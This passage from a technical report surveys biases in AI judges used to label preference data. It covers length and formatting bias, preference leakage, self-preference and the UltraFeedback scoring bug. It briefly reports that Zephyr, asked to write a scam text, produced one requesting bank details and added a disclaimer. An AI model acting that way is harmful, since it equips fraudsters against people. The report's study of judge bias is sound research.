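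Length bias differed in direction as well as size. With a bare prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer answer, Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When Soumik removed content from 25 thorough answers, cutting them to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. The length pairs are flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the intended expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, but the longer answer in those 16 was the original rather than a padded version.

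GPT-4o's near-zero length score is consistent with the Microsoft–Yonsei audit, where changing the length reversed 36.6% of its choices. A judge that switches to the longer answer in some pairs and to the shorter one in others has a high reversal rate and a net score near zero. The score also depends on the prompt. It rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering.

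### Attempts to correct the bias

The combined method significantly improved agreement with people for Claude, Gemini Flash and Llama, by 11.5, 7.5 and 4.5 points, although Llama's gain is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. All three also shifted towards preferring longer answers. The shifts for Gemini Flash and Llama come to a net six verdicts out of 50 and could be noise. Claude's shift was larger, and GPT-4o's was larger still, though GPT-4o's agreement with people didn't noticeably improve. One possible reason is that the prompt's five criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, which a padded answer may appear to satisfy. The human labels may also favour length. In either case, a developer who chose a judging method by its agreement with human labels could end up with a stronger length bias than before.

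Step-by-step reasoning on its own reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik found no method that reduced length bias in every judge and recommends converting responses to the same format before judging them.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) also found that correcting for one bias leaves others in place. On one of its five datasets, the method with the lowest error for position bias, 6.1%, had an error of 11.7% when the researchers scored all the biases together. Their own method, which treats the biases jointly, had a joint error of 7.3%.

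The Microsoft–Yonsei team corrected the verdicts after the judge had made them. Their method uses regression to estimate how much each feature affects the judge's verdicts, then removes that effect without retraining the model. In the earlier example of a judge that favours longer responses, a simple version of the method would subtract the estimated 0.62 from the longer response's score, which would restore the better response's 60% chance of winning.

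This adjustment corrected only about 31.8% of the bias-driven shifts. Soumik's results by topic suggest one reason. If a judge gives markdown a large bonus in maths and none in fiction, a single average deduction is too small for the maths answers and wrongly penalises the stories. A more detailed regression could estimate the effect for each topic, but it would need enough examples of each. The method takes little effort to apply and is useful for ranking models. The remaining bias is more serious in training, because optimisation can enlarge it.

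A majority vote of several judges doesn't correct a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for markdown. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found majority voting unreliable because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. By its formula, three judges that are each right 70% of the time would reach 78% by majority vote if their errors were independent, but only 71% if the correlation between their votes were 0.5.

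Better models are less biased, but they still show some bias. The same study added fixed, harmless padding to responses and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges on twelve biases and found a similar drop. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a susceptibility rate of 66.0% for length, compared with 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's highest rate, 22.1%, was for attractive formatting.

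*The Comparative Trap* reports that judges favour verbosity and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compare two responses than when they score each one alone. Preference labels are comparisons by definition, so the usual way of collecting them may increase the bias. The study's remedy, PRePair, has the judge reason about each response separately before comparing them.

### Experts' paper sections against AI versions

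Format and length are easy to count, and a developer can hold them fixed. Meta's research post *Towards RL for Superhuman Text* (September 2026) describes a preference that persisted after its researchers controlled for length. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes the work in detail. The researchers took published computer-science papers, removed a section such as the abstract or introduction, and asked a model to write a replacement. A judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders.

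In early tests, the AI replacements were two or three times as long as the originals, so Meta told the models to stay within about 15% of the original word count. Judges still preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both far newer than those in Soumik's study.

Giving the judge a rubric made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 generated criteria for each task and the judge scored both sections against them, the AI version scored higher every time. Meta attributes this to rubrics that rewarded breadth and fluency and penalised authors for deliberate omissions. A good introduction doesn't try to cover the whole paper, so it loses points for each omission when scored against a checklist of topics.

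Smaller comparisons suggest the same. In *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer blindly ranked human-written passages against AI rewrites and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while an AI judge preferred it in 5%. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that some models rated their own writing above that of Nobel Prize winners, which may reflect self-preference as well as style.

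Meta's remedy, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics, corrects the judge before training the writing model. Researchers collect passages by experts and generate AI alternatives. They then revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher, train a model against the new rubrics, and repeat to find weaknesses in the improved model's writing. In a preliminary check on 52 paper sections, the experts' passages from held-out papers initially scored an average of 4.2 points below the AI alternatives. After seven rounds of revision they scored 2.76 points above them, having first moved ahead in the fourth round.

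The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. Its best version scored 9.60 on the strictest of three learned rubrics, where 10 is the score assigned to the human originals. The method helped far less with Wikipedia articles. Training raised the score there from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

People made only 38 judgements of the results. Meta's researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 in blind comparisons of sections from their own papers. Readers of short stories preferred the trained model 19 times to 1. Margins like these are very unlikely to be luck, and the training clearly improved the writing. However, these comparisons were all between AI texts, so the claim that the model nearly matches the experts depends on the learned rubrics.

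Those rubrics depend on the expert's version being better. This is a reasonable assumption for good papers, but published introductions vary in quality, and some of the AI replacements may have been clearer. Revising a rubric until the human text always wins could also make it reward signs of human authorship, which a model could then imitate without writing any better. Specialists who wrote neither version could test the assumption directly by comparing expert and AI sections blind. Meta has continued with the method. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to improve how AI research agents communicate with the people they work with.

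### AI preference and real user engagement

Ordinary readers provide another human standard besides experts. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, since raw vote counts depend on how many people saw the page, and sorted them into four levels of engagement. Then they asked language models to write an answer for each level.

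Zhang and colleagues scored every answer for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal and values) and expression (memorable wording). When the models wrote answers meant to get higher engagement, they added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step justification. In the real answers, engagement rose with affect and expression and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. The researchers call this mismatch "logic overbinding".

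They also trained a simple predictor on the AI-written answers and used it to rank the real ones. For all four model families, the correlation with real engagement was slightly negative, between −0.04 and −0.10. The AI-written answers reflected a consistent pattern of what makes an answer popular, but that pattern did not help predict which answers people had voted for.

This experiment measured what models write when they aim for engagement, which may differ from what they choose as judges. Votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a funny answer can beat a correct one, and Zhang and colleagues treat votes only as signals of engagement. Still, the models' additions resemble the features that swayed judges in the Microsoft–Yonsei audit, where structured lists and a practical, professional manner had more influence than narrative.

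The researchers then had a model find the over-explained passages in AI answers, mask them and rewrite them with less explicit reasoning, while keeping each answer's facts and position. This closed 54.4% of the measured gap on average. In a blind comparison with real answers from the same sites, people preferred the revised AI answers 67.4% of the time, even though they identified the real answers as human more often than the revised ones.

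## Judges that favour related models

A judge's preference for lists or a formal tone helps any model that writes that way, and models trained on the judge's own text are especially likely to do so. Developers often use the same few strong models both to write training examples and to grade the models that learn from them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the grades. They use the term for a judge's bias towards models trained on data from the judge or a related model.

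### Preference leakage

In these experiments, a data generator writes responses, a student model learns from them, and a judge scores the student. Li and colleagues define three ways the generator and the judge can be related. The two models may be the same. One may inherit from the other, meaning that a developer made it by fine-tuning the other or by training a new model on the other's output. Or they may belong to the same family, like two versions or sizes of GPT, which usually have similar architectures and overlapping training data.

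For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They chose versions with no earlier instruction tuning, because the tuning data could have included text from another chat model. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on two public sets of questions.

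Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$. The preference leakage score for two generators is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right],\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for the student of generator $i$, and the score measures how far each judge exceeds that average for its own student, relative to the average. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that student in 40%. GPT-4o is then 20% above the average of 50%. Gemini is also 20% above the average for its own student, so the score is 20%. Two judges that agreed would score zero. Because the score is relative, the same gap between judges produces a higher score when the students are unequal. If GPT-4o picked its own student in 90% of comparisons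 and Gemini picked that student in 70%, the score would be 31%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the two generators, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Either GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers, or Gemini's judgements produce most of the bias. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a biased judge also disagrees with a neutral one.

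The next table shows how the score depends on the relation between generator and judge. All the figures come from Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, so their order is more reliable than their exact values.

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
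| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral student that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a second Mistral student. The judge's influence was almost as strong after this extra step. In the family tests, the judges from the same series were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and those from the older series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

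When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their own students' writing, the judges' accuracy was around chance or below. Yet a small classifier could tell which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the training had left traces in the text. When another model rewrote the responses to neutralise their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Some preference leakage is therefore presentation bias, in which the judge favours a style its student has learned.

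Leakage was much weaker when the related model supplied preference labels instead of text to imitate. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on human-written data, then trained it with DPO on that model's choices between pairs of responses. The leakage score was 5.2%, against 23.6% for imitation. In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4's verdicts therefore probably favoured the models trained to imitate it over those trained on its labels.

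### Three explanations for the same figure

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher than their quality warrants. The simplest measure compares the scores a judge gives its own responses with the scores it gives everyone else's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports this gap for ten judges, ranging from 1.09 points in favour of a judge's own responses, for Kimi K2.6, to 0.90 points against them, for a small Qwen model. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

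A raw gap can have several causes. The judge's own response may be better, the judge may share the response's errors, or the judge may be biased towards its own text. As an example of shared errors, a model that wrongly identifies Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president will also approve that error when judging any model's answer. The table uses invented numbers to show how each cause could lead a judge to choose its own response in 60 of 100 comparisons.

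| Cause | Judge picks its own response when it is better | Judge picks its own response when it is worse | Total | Judge picks another model's equally bad response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better responses | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 0 of 40 |
| Shared errors | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 15 of 50 |
| Bias | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 5 of 50 |

Checking the answers against a key would show that the first judge is fair, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other two. That requires replacing the judge's own bad response with another model's and seeing whether the judge still picks the replacement. Shared errors are a realistic possibility, as The Decoder describes experiments in which judges tended to favour models that made errors similar to their own.

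### The quality baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made this substitution in reruns of four earlier studies. They took the cases in which the judge's own response was worse than a rival's, and replaced it with another model's response that had also lost to that rival. For each question, they calculated

$$d = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{sub}}$$

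where $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own response over the rival's, and $p_{\text{sub}}$ is the probability that it votes for the substitute over the same rival's response. In the invented example, the average difference is zero for the judge with shared errors and 20 percentage points for the biased one.

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, eleven judges gave their own wrong answers an average of 39% of the vote. Subtracting the baseline left about 2 points, and only two judges still had a significant bias. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the average fell from 49% to about 7 points, and seven judges still had a significant bias.

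Sample size explains only some of that contrast, because the average remaining bias was also larger on MMLU. The largest Qwen model got only 20 MATH500 problems wrong, and with so few cases only a large bias would be statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that judges may also respond to a persuasive style they acquired in post-training. On news summaries, the baseline reversed the result for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own.

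A substitute that lost to the same rival may still be better or worse than the judge's own response. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer, and then only those from models of similar ability. The results were similar, though less precise.

### Twenty models and responses of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for quality by comparing only equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

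Each of the twenty then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. An answer had to win both times to count. The bias score is

$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of pairs in which model $i$ chose its own answer both times. The baseline $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ comes from pairs written entirely by other models, and is the share in which model $i$ twice chose an answer that the researchers had designated beforehand.

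Eight models had a positive bias, nine had a negative bias, and three were near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias, at +0.307. It chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, choosing its own answers in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%.

Seven of the twenty were poor judges, picking the better answer in fewer than 80 of 100 pairs with a clear difference in quality. The other thirteen were competent, but most were still biased. Six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

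Subtracting the baseline mainly corrects for a judge's inconsistency, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes the judge's general tastes in style. Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so a perfectly consistent judge would have a baseline of about 50%, whatever style it favoured. A judge that favours lists and also writes them will choose its own answers over equally good prose. The score counts this as self-preference, even though the judge would have chosen anyone's list.

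The scores also depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini rate as equal. If they overrate Claude's answers, the alternatives they rate as equal are actually better, and Claude would appear biased against itself even if it judged fairly. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the AI classification on 79.8% of pairs. This is decent support, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, but the classification could still contain errors that affect some models more than others.

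### The medical study

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The main measure of bias for each answer is

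$$b = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{author}}$$

where $r_{\text{author}}$ is the rank that the model gives to its own answer, with 1 the best, and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank that the same answer gets from the other seven judges. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is two places.

Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible for that model. The other judges already placed its answers about second on average, so it could hardly move them up by more than one place.

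Other measures gave quite different results for the same judges. GPT-5.6 Terra moved its own answers up by 2.22 places, yet scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale. The larger Qwen model's answers were weak, and it ranked them above only 30.2% of the alternatives, but it still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

The judges had scored the answers on five criteria before ranking them, so the researchers tested whether this rubric caused the bias. Without it, the average bias on a sample of 100 questions was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. They also repeated the ranking for 200 questions with the models' names visible, and bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 (about 8%). Hiding names, an obvious precaution against self-preference, therefore didn't help in this test.

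A comparison with physicians' judgements is not yet finished, so it is still possible that a judge is sometimes right when it ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do.

### Why the results conflict

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in all its judges, Yang and colleagues found it in fewer than half of theirs, and Roytburg and colleagues found that a quality baseline removed most of it. These results conflict partly because the studies measured self-preference differently. Ansari and colleagues compared several judges on the same answer, which controls for the answer's quality but still counts shared errors as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues removed shared errors as well by comparing how one judge treated two bad answers. A judge that misses mistakes in its own answers because it repeats the same errors when judging could therefore score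 high in the medical study and zero against the quality baseline.

The metrics don't fully explain the results for Claude. Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased against its own answers in Yang and colleagues' study, while Sonnet 5 favoured its own by 0.65 places in the medical study. The difference may come from the model versions, the questions, or the AI scores used to define equal quality. Running both metrics on the same models and answers would help separate these explanations.

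*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that measured bias can depend heavily on the metric, even with the same data. Judges from four open model families compared responses from all four. One common measure of bias is how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others. By this measure, Qwen had a large bias of 16.0 percentage points and Yi had almost none, at −0.4. But this measure does not account for response quality, and Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared how much support different judges gave the same family's responses, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points. By this second measure, all four families had a positive bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

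Differences in quality that people could see did not explain this bias. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged. Familiarity may explain more of it. The judges gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' text, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. The analysis can't show that familiarity caused the bias, but if it did, that would also help to explain why hiding the models' names makes so little difference.

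The size of the bias varies between tasks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in all twelve models that scored image captions. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges of short stories favoured their own model family only slightly.

### Choosing a judge

Family bias is a smaller risk when both responses in a pair come from the policy, as in much of RLAIF. The judge then can't favour one model over another, though it may still favour the response that reads more like its own writing. The risk is greater when a dataset mixes responses from several models, or when a developer uses the judge to compare finished models.

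The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from an unrelated family. Li and colleagues found that leakage fell from 23.6% with the same model to 2.8% with a distantly related one. However, developers rarely disclose whose text they trained on, and the inheritance tests showed that leakage can pass through an intermediate model, so two models from different companies may be more closely related than their names suggest.

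An unrelated judge may also perform poorly. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had a second model review the reasoning of a Qwen judge after adding misleading cues to the questions. GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three of the four kinds of cue. When the prompt claimed that most people favoured a particular option, Kimi K2.5 answered 87.5% of questions correctly on its own, but only 40.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning. These tests didn't involve self-preference, but they show that developers have to test a judge in the role it will have.

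Using judges from several families reduces the influence of any one bias. In a panel with one judge from each of Awuni and colleagues' four families, each judge has a quarter of the vote. The most favoured family would gain about 2.1 points from its own judge and the least favoured about 0.9, so most of the advantage cancels out. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Koyama and colleagues also found that combining several judges reduced bias in caption scores while maintaining performance.

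With a panel, researchers can also estimate the family effect and adjust for it. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used a regression that accounted for each judge's strictness and each model's overall failure rate. Judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, but adjusting for this left the comparison between models largely unchanged.

Human reference labels can reveal errors that a whole panel shares. Li and colleagues used human judgements to test GPT-4 on pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT output. GPT-4's rate of choosing the related model's response when people preferred the other was 17.8 points higher than its rate of making the opposite mistake. Changing the prompt didn't reduce this gap, but adjusting the verdicts with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3 points.

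This kind of check doesn't need a very large sample. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish a 65% win rate from an even split. Label quality may be a bigger obstacle. Awuni and colleagues had three trained annotators label 400 pairs and excluded one annotator for unreliable work. The other two agreed on only 266 pairs.

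## UltraFeedback: scoring errors in a public dataset

After a judge scores responses, software reads the scores and builds preference pairs from them. This step can introduce errors even when the judge is right, as happened in UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023 that has been used to train many open models. People found the error by reading the comments the judge had written alongside its scores.

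### How GPT-4 scored the responses

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They gave each prompt to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which produced about 256,000 responses. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B, and it included strong and weak models from the same families so that a family's writing style would not always accompany good answers or bad ones.

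GPT-4 then judged the responses in two ways. For each of four criteria (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), it received all four responses together, rated each from 1 to 5 and gave reasons. Separately, it received each response alone, wrote a critique as a teacher would, and then gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The overall score is not calculated from the four ratings, so it can be inconsistent with them.

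### From scores to pairs

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, turned the scores into pairs for DPO by taking the highest-scored response as the chosen one and picking one of the other three at random as the rejected one. Picking at random, instead of always rejecting the lowest-scored response, was meant to add variety and make the training task harder. The resulting model, Zephyr-7B, used no human labels. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback.

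Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they took the "highest mean score", which suggests the average of the four ratings. But the data company Argilla found that the pairs came from the overall score, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the public version the same way. Anyone relying on Tunstall and colleagues' wording would have had no reason to worry about an error in the overall score.

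### Critiques that contradicted their scores

In November 2023, staff at Argilla, which makes software for inspecting and labelling data, were preparing their own version of Zephyr. They sorted the pairs by the chosen response's score, highest first, and saw that many of the top responses were poor. When they compared GPT-4's critiques with its scores, they found very negative critiques of responses that had scored 10.

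Argilla developer dvsrepo reported the bug on GitHub in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023). The developer had gone through a few hundred responses with a score of 10, and most were useless according to their critiques. Scores of 1 or less had turned into high ones, such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5.

These values are consistent with multiplication by ten, with 1 becoming 10 and 0.8 becoming 8. The report doesn't identify the faulty code, but a program that read small numbers as fractions of the maximum score would have this effect. GPT-4 had judged the responses correctly, but the conversion turned its low scores into high ones. dvsrepo suggested dividing the affected scores by ten to correct them.

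Another contributor looked for the affected responses by running the critiques through a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 chosen responses had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique, and Argilla later put the number at about 2,000. The fault also shows in the correlation between score and sentiment, which was +0.35 among chosen responses that scored at least 5 but −0.60 among the 9,964 that scored at least 9. In that higher-scoring group, better scores tended to go with more negative critiques.

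The count is approximate because the classifier also made mistakes. It labeled one critique positive with 99% confidence, although the critique was that the model, asked to act as a bank's customer service chatbot, had "provided no output". The contributors caught the mistake because dvsrepo read individual records.

### How one score reverses a pair

One of the faulty records came from a prompt that gave a scientific fact about fertilisation and asked for a question that the fact would answer. The response offered to help with other queries instead, and GPT-4's critique was that it "didn't follow the instruction at all". Suppose that GPT-4 gave this response a 1 and gave the other three responses an 8, a 7 and a 6. (These scores are invented.)

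| Response | GPT-4's score | Score after the error |
|---|---|---|
| A, a good question | 8 | 8 |
| B, an acceptable question | 7 | 7 |
| C, a clumsy question | 6 | 6 |
| D, an offer to help with something else | 1 | 10 |

With the correct scores, A is the chosen response, and D has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. With the error, D is the chosen response, and the rejected one is drawn from A, B and C. Drawing A exactly reverses a correct pair, and drawing B or C still produces a wrong label. In every case, DPO would train the policy to favour an irrelevant offer over an attempt at the task.

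The rule for building pairs increased the error's effect. The 2,000 wrong scores were less than 1% of the 256,000 in the dataset, but they corrupted about 3% of the pairs, because a response wrongly scored 10 was nearly always chosen as the preferred one. An error that turned high scores into low ones would have done less damage, because the next-best response would usually have been chosen instead.

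### Whether the repaired data trained a better model

Argilla averaged the four ratings for each response instead of waiting for corrected scores. It used the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest, excluding ties. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, this changed the chosen response for about 30,000 of roughly 63,000 prompts.

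The bug can explain only about 2,000 of those changes. Most of the others must come from GPT-4 rating the responses side by side in one case and one at a time in the other. When two of the four responses are nearly equal in quality, a small difference in scoring is enough to change which ranks first. So for almost half the prompts, the label depended on which of GPT-4's scores the developer used. Checking for faulty records would not have revealed this effect, which is much larger than the bug's.

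Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model as Zephyr. The last row of the table leaves out TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because UltraFeedback contains prompts from it.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate against an older GPT-3 model | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.2 | 52.9 |
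| Average without TruthfulQA | 51.3 | 52.6 |

This is weak evidence of an improvement. The gap on AlpacaEval is smaller than the margin of error that Tunstall and colleagues gave for Zephyr alone (1.03 points), and GPT-4 both judged the two chat tests and produced the labels. Scores on the academic tests changed more, but Argilla had changed nearly half the labels and also adjusted some training settings, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the bug.

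A better test would correct the 2,000 faulty scores and change nothing else. Argilla planned to compare corrected overall scores with averaged ratings and called the result an open question. In an edit to the Notus model card, dvilasuero added that the Zephyr team had run its own experiment to check the new way of building pairs, but gave no figures. A small effect would not be surprising, since reward models can tolerate a random flip rate far above 3%. However, these errors were not random and always favoured a response that GPT-4 had marked as bad.

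Cui and colleagues had also compared the two kinds of score by training reward models on each, along with other public data. The model trained on averaged ratings matched human choices 71.0% of the time across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. Most of the difference came from one dataset, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. They suggested that averaged ratings did better because separate criteria are more precise and rating responses side by side keeps the standard steady. If they trained on the scores as first released, the conversion error is another possible explanation.

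### What agreement with people could and couldn't reveal

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people by asking three students to label 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. Of these pairs, 100 came from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. With three possible answers, two judges who choose at random agree 33% of the time, so the agreement rates look low beside those for tasks with only two answers.

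| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one annotator, on average | 59.7% |
| Two annotators, on average | 56.1% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of the three annotators | 68.6% |

GPT-4 agreed with the annotators slightly more often than they agreed with one another. If the three answers were equally common, these two rates correspond to kappas of about 0.40 and 0.34. GPT-4 agreed more often with the majority vote, as expected if much of the disagreement is individual error, because voting removes some of that error. These results support using GPT-4 to judge typical pairs, but they also show how often the labels would change if someone else had made them.

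Averages can also hide differences that point in opposite directions. On 266 pairs for which human annotators had a majority verdict, the annotators gave Cui and colleagues' own models a win rate of 64.3%, and GPT-4 gave them 67.3%. But the human win rate was 11 points higher than GPT-4's on the Evol-Instruct test set (68.1% against 57.1%) and 14.7 points lower on UltraChat (46.3% against 61.0%).

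This kind of check would have missed the conversion error because it tests GPT-4's judgement, which was sound. A random sample of 100 finished pairs would also have contained only about three faulty ones, and three more disagreements would not stand out when annotators disagree on more than 40% of pairs. Argilla found the error because it looked at the extreme scores, where most of the records were wrong, and because Cui and colleagues had published the critiques as well as the scores.

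### Four criteria and one verdict

Even with the conversion fixed, someone still has to decide how to combine the four ratings. Suppose a user asks about a medicine. One response is direct and complete but overconfident, and GPT-4 gives it 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness and 3 for honesty. A more careful response gets 3, 4, 5 and 5. The careful response wins on a plain average, by 4.25 to 4.0, but if helpfulness counts double, the direct one wins, by 4.2 to 4.0. The label therefore depends on the choice of weights, even when every rating and calculation is correct. If the dataset stores only "chosen" and "rejected", its users can't see how the ratings were weighted.

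Such conflicts are probably common in UltraFeedback because Cui and colleagues gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow when responding. One response to a prompt might come from a model told to admit uncertainty with words such as "perhaps", and another from a model told to be positive and engaging.

Safety is not one of the four criteria. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about it, and Tunstall and colleagues left it out of their work on Zephyr. When they asked Zephyr to write a scam text message, it wrote one that requested the reader's bank details, then added a disclaimer about educational purposes.

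*Helpful or Safe?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested which values the finished labels reflect. It re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with reward models and counted how often each model gave the chosen response the higher score.

| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general quality | 74.6% |
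| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 45.2% |

The last two rows come from the same model, so the gap between them is due to the criterion, not model size or design. The model learned to score safety from separate safety data. Its safety scores agree with the labels less often than the 50% expected by chance, and chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% about 3% of the time (p = 0.033).

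This is good evidence that the labels do not measure safety. It is harder to tell whether they favour helpfulness at the expense of safety. Most prompts in a general dataset raise no safety issue, and on those the safety score may be close to random. If it were random on 90% of pairs and the labels went against it on all of the other 10%, agreement would be 45%. Agreement would also be 45% if the safety scorer scored short or cautious responses slightly higher on every topic. The overall rate therefore cannot distinguish a real conflict between values from a presentation bias in the scorer.

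The high figures also need careful interpretation. Two general scorers may agree with GPT-4 because all three reward quality, or because all three reward length and neat formatting. Skywork's 73.0% is the more independent result, since its developers trained it without UltraFeedback. A gap between scorers shows that they reward different things, but not which of them is right. Finding out would require selecting the pairs in which safety is at stake and having people judge them, though people also disagree about such trade-offs.

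### Filtering out doubtful pairs

Developers can also use a second scorer to clean the data by dropping every pair in which it ranks the rejected response higher. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried this on five public datasets. Their reward model ranked the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and three of the others.

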